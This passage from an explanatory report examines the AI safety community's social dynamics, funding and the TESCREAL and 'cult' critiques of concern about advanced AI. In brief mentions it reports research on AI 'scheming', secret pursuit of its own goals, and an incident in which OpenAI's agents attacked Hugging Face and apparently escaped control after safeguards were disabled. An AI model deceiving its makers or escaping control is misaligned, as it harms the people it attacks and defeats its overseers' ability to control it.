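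Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the forums and career advice with an imaginary student. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds forums that discuss the future of AI, and chooses a career in reducing its risks. The student then goes to work at a technology company, building language models and reading safety papers from the forums in the evenings. The community has supplied the arguments, the friends and the career plan, so a student who later doubts the danger has a lot to lose. Belonging evidently does not require complete agreement, however. Ahmed told Hendrix about people who wear effective altruist merchandise and say that they like the community but do not agree with all its ideas.

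Forecasting turns speculation into dates and percentages that other people can quote. Community members then use these numbers to choose careers and research projects, which makes the forecasts seem more solid than the judgements behind them. Different ways of forecasting can give very different answers. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) lists median dates for human-level AI of 2047 from an AI Impacts survey of 1,714 researchers, 2031 from 154 forecasters on the site Metaculus, and 2032 from 313 on the prediction market Manifold. These groups were asked different questions at different times, so culture can't explain the whole gap of about 15 years.

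Members of the AI safety community post work on forums without peer review, and others build on it quickly because they think time is short. A shared assumption can pass from one post to the next without anyone defending it. Ahmed wanted to know what people who work on alignment do every day and how they can tell they are getting closer to their goal. She interviewed some of them, and the Science & Justice Research Center (2025) announced a talk on her preliminary findings.

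Prize competitions draw in newcomers and pay them to think about the sponsor's questions. Some reward persuasion, such as a 2022 competition that offered $20,000 for short arguments that would convince people to take AI safety seriously. A contest of that kind produces better arguments for one side, whether or not that side is right. Other contests have paid for objections.

The study is good evidence that these practices exist and support one another, but much weaker evidence of how much any of them changes what people believe, because Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe one community in depth and did not compare it closely with others. Starting from a single funder may also have made the community look more united than it is, since people with the same funder are likely to have something in common.

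### Who counts as a safety researcher

Anyone who reports what "AI safety experts" think has to decide whom to include. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe that many people in the field would define it as work to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Yet the same people often treat research on biased algorithms, misinformation or privacy as marginal, and reserve the name for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause. Philosophers would say that the "manifest" concept, which people believe they are using, differs from the "operative" concept, which determines how they apply the word. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to adopt the broad definition in practice and to judge each project by the harm it could prevent. They point out that a field's boundaries affect what its researchers read, who they work with and who governments consult as experts.

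The boundary also affects how much weight expert agreement deserves. If only people who work on catastrophe count as AI safety experts, it is unsurprising that those experts worry about it. Suppose 100 of them put the risk at 20% on average, and 100 researchers on bias and privacy put it at 2%. Counting both groups as AI safety experts would lower the field's average from 20% to 11% without any new evidence. The lower average would not be more accurate, because someone who studies biased hiring software may know very little about whether people could control a superintelligence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a good case for more cooperation between the two groups, but changing who counts as an expert is not a way to estimate the risk.

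### How a close community could become overconfident

Selection could make the field more worried than other people who know the same arguments, even if joining it never changed anyone's mind. Suppose 1,000 students read the case for catastrophe. Afterwards 200 of them put the risk at 20% and 800 put it at 1%, an average of 4.8%. If half of the worried students and 1% of the others go into AI safety, the field gains 108 people, whose average is about 18.6%:

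(100 × 20% + 8 × 1%) ÷ 108 ≈ 18.6%

A journalist who interviewed only those 108 would get nearly four times the average of everyone who had considered the case.

Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, so its organisers can be very choosy. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently hired a team, said it was "just so much easier" to take on someone he already knew. This shows that the field is selective, but not that it selects people for their beliefs. A training programme could test this by asking applicants to estimate the risk from AI when they apply. If applicants were no more worried than other machine learning students, selection at that stage could not explain the field's views.

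Members may also defer to people they respect. Estimates that people have copied from each other contain much less information than independent ones. If the errors of 100 forecasters have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, their average is only about as reliable as that of two independent forecasters:

100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 2

Some of the best evidence of deference comes from members themselves. *Big Picture AI Safety* is based on interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked what mistakes the community had made, they commonly mentioned too little independent thought, too much insularity and too much reliance on theoretical argument. But the interviewees also disagreed a lot. Seven accepted, to some degree, the usual story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it. Four thought AI would probably improve extremely fast once it could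 do AI research, and one thought this unlikely.

The interviewees disagreed less about whether AI was an existential risk, because the interviewer had approached only people who took that idea at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the most pessimistic views were also missing. A better test of deference would be to record newcomers' private estimates of the risk when they join and again a year later. If the estimates did not move towards those of senior colleagues, deference would be a poor explanation for the newcomers' views. Even if they did, researchers would still have to find out whether the newcomers had copied their colleagues or been persuaded by good arguments.

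Shared funders could have a similar effect. According to Transformer, American federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, so many organisations rely on a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism. Researchers and funders also have close personal ties. Christiano, for instance, is married to a senior adviser on AI at Coefficient Giving. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has attributed the popularity of mechanistic interpretability (trying to work out what a model is computing internally) to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. In a response to Transformer's article, a lawyer complained that people tailor their plans to funders who want a certain number of recruits to full-time safety work.

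This is evidence that donors influence which methods researchers use and how they describe their plans, but it is weaker evidence that donors make anyone exaggerate the danger. To test that, somebody could compare researchers who depend on these donors with researchers who do similar experiments with other funding, and check whether grantees who publish reassuring results lose their funding. Outsiders need to know who paid for what, but Ahmed told Hendrix that she and colleagues had seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's links with effective altruism.

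Company money may well bias the published evidence in the opposite direction. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee described a large group of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for unflattering implications. If these accounts are accurate, some alarming results go unpublished, and people who read only what the companies publish will worry too little.

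Publishing outside peer review gives strangers one less chance to find a mistake. David Krueger, a professor of AI in Montreal who works on safety himself, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not submit to the usual machine learning conferences. They answered that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. Peer review is slow, though, and even the fastest conferences take about three months, according to Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research. Peer review in computer science also works poorly, because overworked reviewers increasingly pass the job to ChatGPT.

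Still, much safety research goes through peer review. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, of which 97.1% appeared at conferences on machine learning or language processing. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72% of them. Almost none of the papers were about catastrophic risk. Reviewers therefore check many of the technical methods, but rarely the argument that makes the work seem urgent. The count can't show how much work is never reviewed. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), another survey of the peer-reviewed literature, acknowledges that it leaves out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where some of the main discussions take place.

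Transformer also quotes a paper warning that studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues goals of its own, could repeat the mistakes of research on ape language. Most scheming papers are written by a small group of people who expect dangerous AI soon, so they may read too much into what a model does. In the 1970s, researchers who hoped that apes could learn sign language often saw meaning in their gestures. One of them, Herbert Terrace, was able to check his interpretation against videotapes, and found that his chimpanzee had mostly been imitating its teachers.

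*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes rules that would make such checks easier, including a requirement to release research materials. Outside specialists could then repeat a random sample of experiments from the forums and another from conferences. If the same share of results held up in both samples, the lack of peer review would be no reason to distrust the forums' experiments. The comparison would settle little about the longer arguments for catastrophe, which nobody can check by repeating an experiment.

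### What can be said in the community's defence

Every research field recruits students, teaches them its vocabulary and depends on grants. Ahmed largely agrees. When people ask her whether the community is distorting institutions such as think tanks and foundations, she answers that it is using them as their founders intended. AI ethics researchers also collaborate mostly with each other. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%.

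Roytburg and Miller describe a schism, but their data show a lot of mixing. They classified authors by the keywords in their papers, and 51% of those with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. They also left out preprints and forums, so they missed the part of the safety community that critics consider most insular.

Other fields also have recruitment and shared funding, which is a good reason not to treat them as proof that the AI safety community is dogmatic. The comparison is a weaker answer to the charge of overconfidence. A young particle physicist may share all of her professors' assumptions, but the detector can still fail to find the particle they predicted. Experiments on existing models can surprise safety researchers in the same way, but they can't yet show whether people could control a superintelligence. On that question, researchers have to rely more on criticism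 from other people to find their mistakes.

Critics of the community work in close groups too. The editors of the special issue that included the Ahmed study told Hendrix that they had gathered papers that were struggling to find a publisher. Earlier reviewers had objected that some of these papers were too negative or generalised too much about people. The editors then had the contributors review each other's work in a process they called "supportive". Anyone who distrusts safety papers because like-minded colleagues reviewed them should be equally wary of the special issue, though this is no reason to reject the study's findings.

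The community also pays people to criticise its views. In 2022 Beckstead, then at the FTX Future Fund, announced prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed either the fund's basic assumptions about AI or a panel of superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. After FTX went bankrupt, he wrote that the prizes would probably never be paid. Open Philanthropy then held its own contest, for which it reports receiving 135 entries. *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* records that six winning entries shared $225,000. One was Bates's essay, with its low estimate of the risk from AGI, and another argued that AI systems are very unlikely to deceive their makers by default. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a report on a tournament about existential risk. Transformer, which published the article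 on insularity, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.

So the funder does reward people who disagree with it, which a group that only wanted to protect a creed would be unlikely to do. But the two awards came to only $300,000, about 0.15% of the $205 million it later spent on transformative AI, although it also recommended $6.3 million for the institute's research over three years. The funder also chose the questions and the judges. A stricter test is whether the criticism changed its grants. If it spent its money as it would have without the contest, the prizes did little more than publicize the objections.

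Several senior scientists share the community's concern but did not come to it through the community. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had worked on neural networks for decades before they began to warn of extinction. Stuart Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook long before he founded a centre for safe AI at Berkeley in 2016. None of them was recruited by a campus reading group or needed an effective altruist's grant to have a career. Their example shows that people can come to share the concern without a social reason to do so.

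Eminent researchers who came to worry about AI, such as Hinton and Bengio, did not necessarily reach the concern independently, since they could read Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Citing only the eminent people who became worried is also selective. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for the same body of research, heard the same arguments and rejected them. Their disagreement is good evidence that knowledge of neural networks is compatible with either view.

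### "AI as normal technology" as a worldview

Narayanan and Kapoor set out a rival view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and call it a worldview. They think a worldview combines assumptions, vocabulary, ways of interpreting evidence, methods, predictions and perhaps values, which reinforce one another. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should control, and that it will change society over decades. They don't mean that it is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. The table compares their main assumptions with those common among people who expect superintelligence soon.

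| Question | Superintelligence soon | AI as normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the pace of change? | How fast the models improve | How fast organisations learn to use them |
| What does greater intelligence bring? | Power over people who have less of it | Limited gains in tasks such as forecasting and persuasion |
| What keeps AI safe? | Models that have the right goals | Monitoring, restricted access and other controls around the model |
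| What should governments do? | Restrict the most powerful models | Make society better able to withstand accidents and misuse |

This worldview has institutions too. Narayanan directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, where Kapoor did his doctoral research. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the essay, and the two continue the argument in their own newsletter, which is not peer reviewed. The same Princeton centre produced the study of the AI safety community, and it describes Ahmed's four co-authors as her colleagues there. A sociologist could ask of this group what Ahmed and colleagues asked of the other: whether students who doubt the hype are more likely to apply, whether they adopt their supervisors' estimates, and whether the centre's funders prefer work on present harms. Nobody seems to have studied this group in similar detail,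 so the lack of evidence of such problems doesn't show that it is free of them.

People with different worldviews can also draw opposite lessons from the same event. Someone who expects superintelligence may see the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as an early case of AI escaping control, while someone who thinks of AI as normal technology may see it as a security failure, since OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards. Both descriptions fit the facts. Narayanan and Kapoor would find it harder to explain a similar escape from a system with all its controls working, or AI taking over most of the work in hospitals, courts and factories within a few years. If models keep improving rapidly for several more years while those places change only slowly, that would support their view of the pace of change, but not their view that people could control a superintelligence.

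## Concern about advanced AI described as a political ideology or a secular religion

Narayanan and Kapoor call their own outlook a worldview without meaning it as a criticism, but people who call fear of advanced AI an ideology, a religion or a cult usually are criticizing it. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes the quarrel between AI ethics and alignment researchers and records a claim that certain ideologies undermine the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of alignment work. Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres have developed that claim furthest. Gebru is a computer scientist who studies bias in AI and founded DAIR. Torres is a philosopher who spent about a decade among longtermists before turning against them. They published their paper in *First Monday* in 2024, in the same special issue as the Ahmed study.

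### Seven movements in one acronym

Gebru and Torres wanted to know why companies are trying to build AGI. Jaiswal (2025) recounts in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that they read the writings of leading figures, press investigations into who funds whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They concluded that seven movements were behind the attempt, and formed the word TESCREAL from the movements' initials. The dates in the table come mostly from Globaia, a website that summarises the paper for general readers.

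| Movement | Main idea | Beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds | The word became popular in 1957, the movement in the late 1980s |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and life can expand without limit, with the help of free markets | Extropy Institute, 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring change too fast for people to understand | The word dates from 1991 |
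| Cosmism (modern) | Humans will merge with machines, spread through space and remake the universe | *A Cosmist Manifesto*, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better, and should apply this to AI | LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
| Longtermism | Influencing the far future is a moral priority | The word dates from 2017 |

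The argument has four premises:

1. The seven movements share so many people and ideas that they form a single "bundle".
2. The bundle descends from Anglo-American eugenics and keeps some of its attitudes.
3. The bundle motivates the race to build AGI.
4. Companies in the race use the language of safety to avoid accountability for harm they already cause.

Someone could accept the fourth premise and reject the other three, since a company can misuse talk of safety whatever its founders read.

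### Shared people and shared assumptions

Bostrom has ties to most of the seven. He took part in the Extropians' mailing list and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. In a conversation with Gebru, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres adds that Bostrom helped to found longtermism and that his Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Ben Goertzel was an Extropian, like Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" and wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*.

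These ties are real, but they are among leaders. Ten leaders who each belonged to several movements could connect all seven even if each of their 10,000 followers belonged to only one. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said he has never met a cosmist. Torres's Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* also defines a "TESCREAList" inconsistently, first as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle and later as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". Many effective altruists who read LessWrong would meet only the second definition.

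James Hughes and Eli Sennesh answered an early version of the thesis in a 2023 essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They argued that the term TESCREAL lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles, and that the theory behind it resembles a conspiracy theory. Hughes, a sociologist, is a left-wing transhumanist who wants everyone to have access to enhancement, whereas the Extropians trusted free markets to steer the future. In Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), Hughes and Sennesh still dispute the acronym and look for an alternative to "bourgeois futurism".

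Hughes's politics are a good reason not to treat transhumanism as one political programme. The comparison with a conspiracy theory is less fair, because Gebru and Torres do not allege a secret plan. According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres accept that people working on AGI may not realise how close they are to these ideas. But that concession makes the premise harder to test. If an ideology can drive people who don't hold it and have barely heard of it, critics need to say what evidence would show that it was not driving them.

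Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine with links to effective altruism, accepts part of the first premise. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop and Andreessen thinks delaying it will lead to deaths, but Brennan observes that both believe human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would both look like liberal democrats to a medieval peasant. The acronym TESCREAL can therefore help outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley leave unspoken. It misleads when critics use it to infer what somebody believes, since many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

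### The eugenic ancestry

Eugenicists tried to improve humanity's inherited qualities by influencing who had children. The movement began with Francis Galton in Victorian Britain, and in the 20th century American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in its name. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. They date a second wave to the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to let individuals choose improvements within a single generation. The biologist Julian Huxley is their main link between eugenics and transhumanism. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

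They also argue that the old attitudes survive. In 1996 Bostrom sent the Extropians' mailing list an email that called Black people less intelligent than white people. He apologised in 2023 and said the email did not represent his views, but Torres objected that he had not withdrawn the claim about race and intelligence. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, among the existential risks. In the same passage he noted that measured IQ had been rising and that genetic engineering would probably make the problem irrelevant. Globaia also reports that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a scoring system that took points from people with an IQ below 120.

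The origins of transhumanism are well documented, but those of effective altruism are much less clear. Effective altruism draws more on the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that people in rich countries must help the distant poor. Torres points out that Singer also defended ending the lives of some disabled newborn babies. Even if that is a eugenic attitude, the resemblance does not show that effective altruism came from eugenics.

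Even if concern about AI were proven to descend from eugenics, that would not be evidence about what a superintelligence would do. The eugenicist Francis Galton introduced the statistical idea of correlation, and his successors Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, also eugenicists, developed much of modern statistics. Researchers who measure racial bias in algorithms use their methods, and nobody thinks this makes the results false. A debunking argument that rejects the fear of AI because of its link to the eugenicist Julian Huxley would still need to show that the belief was formed in an unreliable way.

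The history is more relevant to values. In a series on the seven movements, the University of Fribourg asks who decides which changes to human beings count as improvements, and who would benefit from them. *Whose Safety?* draws on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter to argue that the promised utopia claims to free all humanity but relies on an idea of the human that leaves out Black and marginalised people. These are serious objections to the future transhumanists hope for, and to letting them set priorities for everyone else, but people who share these objections could still put the risk of extinction at 10%.

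*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to the critics, tracing their language to 20th-century theological disputes about whether humanity can build the kingdom of God on Earth. Even if this is right, it does little to refute Gebru and Torres, just as tracing Yudkowsky's ideas to Huxley does little to refute him.

### One bundle with opposite demands

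Some of the best evidence that these ideas helped start the race comes from people in it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, by getting many people interested in it and helping DeepMind get funding. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, also co-founded two organisations that study existential risk. Gebru says that effective altruists gave Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars.

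The ideas' influence on the race today is less certain. Torres says in *TESCREAL* that the ideas have had enormous influence in Silicon Valley since about 2015. Torres also accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits, and profit might be enough to keep the race going. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, also says it is pursuing AGI, but has no obvious connection with the Extropians. To separate the two motives, a historian could look for decisions in which they conflicted, such as a laboratory giving up profitable products to concentrate on AGI.

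The bundle includes both people who want AGI built quickly and people who want it stopped, which Torres does not see as a problem for the thesis. In the conversation with Gebru, Torres says accelerationists and "doomers" imagine the same future of digital minds and space colonies, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everybody. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) similarly finds that people can use longtermism to support warnings about AGI or to present AGI as necessary for humanity's long-term future.

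That reply is a major concession. If two people share an ideology and one puts the risk at 1% and the other at 95%, the ideology can't explain the difference. It may explain why both think about AGI so much. But the public dispute is about whose estimate is better, and on Torres's own account, an outsider can't predict someone's estimate from their membership of the bundle.

Nor does the concern depend on longtermism. Torres describes longtermists as moved by huge numbers of future people, up to 10⁵⁸ digital minds in Bostrom's estimate, which make even a minute reduction in risk seem more valuable than anything done for the poor today. Brennan replies that philosophers generally regard such arguments as paradoxes to be solved, and that people who worry about AI typically expect it soon and think the danger substantial. With a 10% risk, the expected loss is enormous even if only the 8 billion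 people now alive count:

0.10 × 8 billion = 800 million deaths

Brennan goes on to say that philosophy hardly enters into the disagreement, which is really about facts. This is true of whether to worry, but not of how much to sacrifice. Yudkowsky has supported an international treaty that would allow military strikes on forbidden data centres, even at some risk of nuclear war. Suppose that a strike had a 1% chance of starting a war that killed 5 billion people, an expected loss of 50 million lives. If only people now alive count, the strike breaks even when it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points. If a trillion future people count too, and the war would leave enough survivors to have descendants, it breaks even at about 0.005 points:

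50 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.6%

50 million ÷ 1,008 billion ≈ 0.005%

Two people who made identical estimates of every danger could therefore disagree completely about the strike. Brennan answers that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945. They have, but very few gave such weight to people who might live in a million years.

### Talk of safety and the avoidance of blame

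In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres accuse the movement to build AGI of using the words "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. They argue that a company that describes its work as protecting humanity can call itself a safety organisation while selling products that harm people. They also argue that describing models as almost human draws attention away from the company's responsibility for what the models do.

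A third argument, included in the Center for Genetics and Society's extract from the paper, is that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific purpose but cannot properly test an undefined one. An engineer who designs a lift knows the maximum load and can exceed it in a trial. Nobody can list everything that people will ask of a machine meant to do any intellectual task, so no set of trials can cover all its uses. Developers can still test for particular dangers, such as skill at hacking, and ordinary computers are general-purpose machines too. Within those limits the argument is sound, and it doesn't depend on anybody's connection with eugenics.

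Many alignment researchers would accept this point, since they also fear that tests on today's models won't show how a more capable one will behave. Gebru and Torres want companies to build well-defined systems instead of AGI. According to Brennan, Torres has also supported a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky wants something similar, although Torres considers his movement dangerous.

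Müller and Spielkamp make the case about accountability without using the acronym in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, which sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions. They argue that extinction is a convenient risk for companies to discuss, because their profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it escapes. They add that longtermist calculations ignore slower routes to disaster, such as human rights violations that weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against any threat.

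The point about convenience was stronger when companies only talked about extinction, because warnings that lead to compulsory outside tests or delays cost them money. Müller and Spielkamp also separate the claim that future people matter, which they accept, from the calculations they reject. They document influence in a way that others can check. Open Philanthropy's fellowship placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich then became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows access to a policymaker, but showing that the adviser changed Heinrich's proposals would require comparing them before and after the placement.

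### Heaven, doom and the few who understand

Scholars of religion began comparing AI with apocalyptic belief well before anyone coined the acronym. For *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci studied popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and interviewed robotics researchers and users of the virtual world Second Life. He found a pattern also found in ancient Jewish and Christian texts. Believers feel trapped in a corrupt world and expect a sudden break, after which they will live for ever in a perfect world in new, purified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil expected people to escape their biological bodies by transferring their minds to machines. Geraci argued that such promises also helped researchers win prestige and funding.

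The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied both hope and despair about AI, including a thought experiment called Roko's basilisk. In 2010, a user of the forum LessWrong suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had foreseen it but had not helped to build it. Some readers were distressed, and the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, deleted the discussion. Singler compared the idea with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. She also collected posts by social media users who said that an algorithm had "blessed" them, mostly because it had brought them an audience or a good job.

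Torres calls the whole bundle a religion invented by atheists. In Torres's account, heaven is a future that people build for themselves, and believers who die too early can pay a company to freeze their bodies until somebody can revive them. Torres likens AGI to God if it obeys and to a demon if it doesn't. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, once said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Brennan answers that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about it.

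The comparison with religion helps explain some features of the AI safety community. Its members think the fate of the world depends on a small number of people, which makes it easier to understand why they change careers or move across the world to work on alignment. They share vivid stories, private jargon and a sense that outsiders haven't grasped what is coming. Religious imagery also comes easily to anyone describing a being that knows more than people do. *ASI as the New God* (2024) recommends that developers make their systems open to inspection so that users don't credit them with infallible judgement.

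But the comparison with religion is weakest for the people who are most worried. In a Christian apocalypse the faithful are saved, whereas Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to kill everyone, including those who saw it coming. Understanding the danger helps only by giving people a chance to prevent it. Palladium also notes that medieval and early modern movements that expected Christ's return looked forward to a permanent utopia, while people who fear a technological apocalypse expect only destruction.

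### The same story about nuclear war

Nuclear war is a difficult example for anyone who thinks apocalyptic stories are probably false. After 1945, physicists warned that civilisation could end suddenly, that only a new world order could save it, and that the public had not understood the danger. In 1947 their magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put a clock set to seven minutes to midnight on its cover. Preachers said the Book of Revelation had foretold the bomb. These accounts of nuclear war had every element that Geraci and Torres identify except personal immortality.

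The weapons were also real. Two had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and by 1986 the world had about 70,000. Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, adds that strategists used the most advanced formal models of the time to plan for mutual destruction. But some popular beliefs about nuclear war were exaggerated. In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), drifting fallout kills every human being, though fallout from the arsenals of that time would have killed far fewer people. A true claim (that a war could kill hundreds of millions) and a false one (that fallout would kill everybody) had the same story form, and people could tell them apart only by measuring blast, radiation and winds.

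Schliesser sees Christian ideas about the end of the world in both environmentalism and longtermism, and finds it odd that environmentalists and longtermists have so little to do with each other. Anyone who dismisses the fear of AI because of this resemblance would also have to dismiss global warming, even though temperature measurements provide evidence for it.

An apocalyptic question can also become a scientific one. The Stoics of ancient Greece and Rome believed that worlds regularly came to an end. Schliesser thinks their influence, through the Roman writer Seneca, is almost certainly why astronomers after Newton asked whether the solar system was stable. Trying to answer that question led to much of the 18th century's progress in mathematics. In 2009 two French astronomers studied it by running about 2,500 simulations of the planets' future, and the results did not depend on where the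 question came from. In roughly 1% of the simulations, Mercury's orbit became dangerously stretched within five billion years.

The story form can still affect how much a belief's popularity is worth as evidence. Suppose a listener gives a warning a 10% chance of being sound, then learns that it has become popular. If dull warnings become popular 80% of the time when they are sound and 20% when they aren't, popularity multiplies the odds by four. If people enjoy tales of doom, an unsound apocalyptic warning might become popular 60% of the time, and popularity multiplies the odds by only 1.33:

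Dull warning: (1 ÷ 9) × 4 ≈ 0.44, or a probability of about 31%

Apocalyptic warning: (1 ÷ 9) × 1.33 ≈ 0.15, or a probability of about 13%

A listener who notices the religious pattern should therefore give less weight to the number of believers. This is a reason to keep their estimate near 10%, but not to go below that. The nuclear case does not support the fear of superintelligence either, because physicists in 1945 could point to a working bomb.

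### A violent offshoot

People who call the rationalists a cult often mention the Zizians, a small group named after Ziz, the pseudonym of its central figure. Ziz moved to the San Francisco area in the 2010s hoping to work on AI safety and attended rationalist workshops, then fell out with the organisations that ran them. In 2019 police arrested several members at a protest outside a rationalist retreat. The group combined ideas about decision-making from LessWrong with an extreme form of veganism and a theory that the two halves of a brain can be different people. By early 2025 police had linked the group to the deaths of six people, who were a landlord, a Border Patrol agent, the parents of one associate and two people from the group. Several people connected with it have faced murder charges.

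The case shows that some people can combine rationalist ideas with other ideas and end up in a dangerous group. Brennan, who was not writing about the Zizians, thinks it is generally hazardous for a community to act on philosophical conclusions that other people only discuss. Many rationalists therefore talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion even if they can't find the mistake. This habit is more necessary in a community that encourages unusual reasoning than in most others.

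An offshoot like the Zizians is a poor guide to the beliefs of the community it left. If a dozen Zizians came from a community of 10,000, they were about one in 800. To judge whether that is high, a critic would need to know the rate of violence among similar people outside the community. A LessWrong post warned readers about Ziz in February 2023, nearly two years before the last three deaths. The known victims weren't AI researchers, so the killings are only weak evidence that fear of AI makes people violent. The group's crimes also have no bearing on whether people could control a superintelligence.

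### "Doomsday cult" and "cult of AI" in 2026

People called concern about advanced AI a religion much more often after Coxon resigned. On 16 September Fox News posted an interview with Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software to armies and companies. He said effective altruism was the dominant culture of the AI laboratories and called it "a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult". He said its prophecies had no basis in technical reality and that its members had been making them since the early 2000s, "before AI was a thing". He wanted Americans to use AI to create jobs and prosperity instead. Townhall (2026), a conservative site, repeated his words in an argument against new regulation. The article described fraud, deepfakes and hacking as real problems but said existing laws cover many of them.

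A day later, Nathalie Maréchal attacked a different group of believers in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026). The paper describes a "cult of AI" among billionaires who expect to build an all-knowing machine, merge with it and replace humanity. Its main example is Musk, whose company SpaceX told investors in June that the industry was close to AGI. Maréchal believes the cult aims to make human labour unnecessary and replace democracy with rule by the rich. Maréchal draws on Gebru and Torres but admits that colleagues dislike the acronym, and suggests alternatives such as astrophysicist Adam Becker's phrase "the ideology of technological salvation", which is almost identical to Newport's.

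| Critic | Who the believers are | What the critic wants |
|---|---|---|
| Sankar and Townhall | Researchers who predict extinction | Use of AI to create jobs and prosperity (Sankar), and reliance mainly on existing laws (Townhall) |
| Maréchal | Billionaires and companies that promise AGI | Resistance to their power, in defence of democracy and human rights |
| Gebru and Torres | Both groups | Well-defined systems instead of AGI |

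The critics would count each other's allies as members of the cult. Peter Thiel co-founded Palantir and chairs its board, and Gebru and Torres name him among the billionaires who hold TESCREAL beliefs or share their vision of the future. Sankar says the believers are obsessed with creating a "machine god". Maréchal might describe them the same way, but Townhall uses Sankar's words to argue against new regulation. Since the same label is used to argue for both more and less control of AI companies, it can't add much to either argument. Each argument depends mainly on the critic's beliefs about what the technology can do and who should control it.

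Sankar's dates also conflict with the charge that AI companies invented the danger to promote themselves, because those dates make the prediction older than the companies. Ball says both that the industry has imposed the story and that it has exploited a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines. These claims can both be true if companies took over an old belief and changed it to suit themselves. To show that, a critic would need to find a part of the belief that appeared only after companies had a use for it. One candidate is the conclusion that a careful company should build superintelligence before a careless one does, but Yudkowsky's institute already hoped in the 2000s to be the first to build superintelligence and to make it safe.

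The early date does support a weaker criticism. People who feared superintelligence in 2000 can't have based that fear on studying language models, so they must have started from general arguments. Those arguments could still be good, as Szilard's were in 1933.

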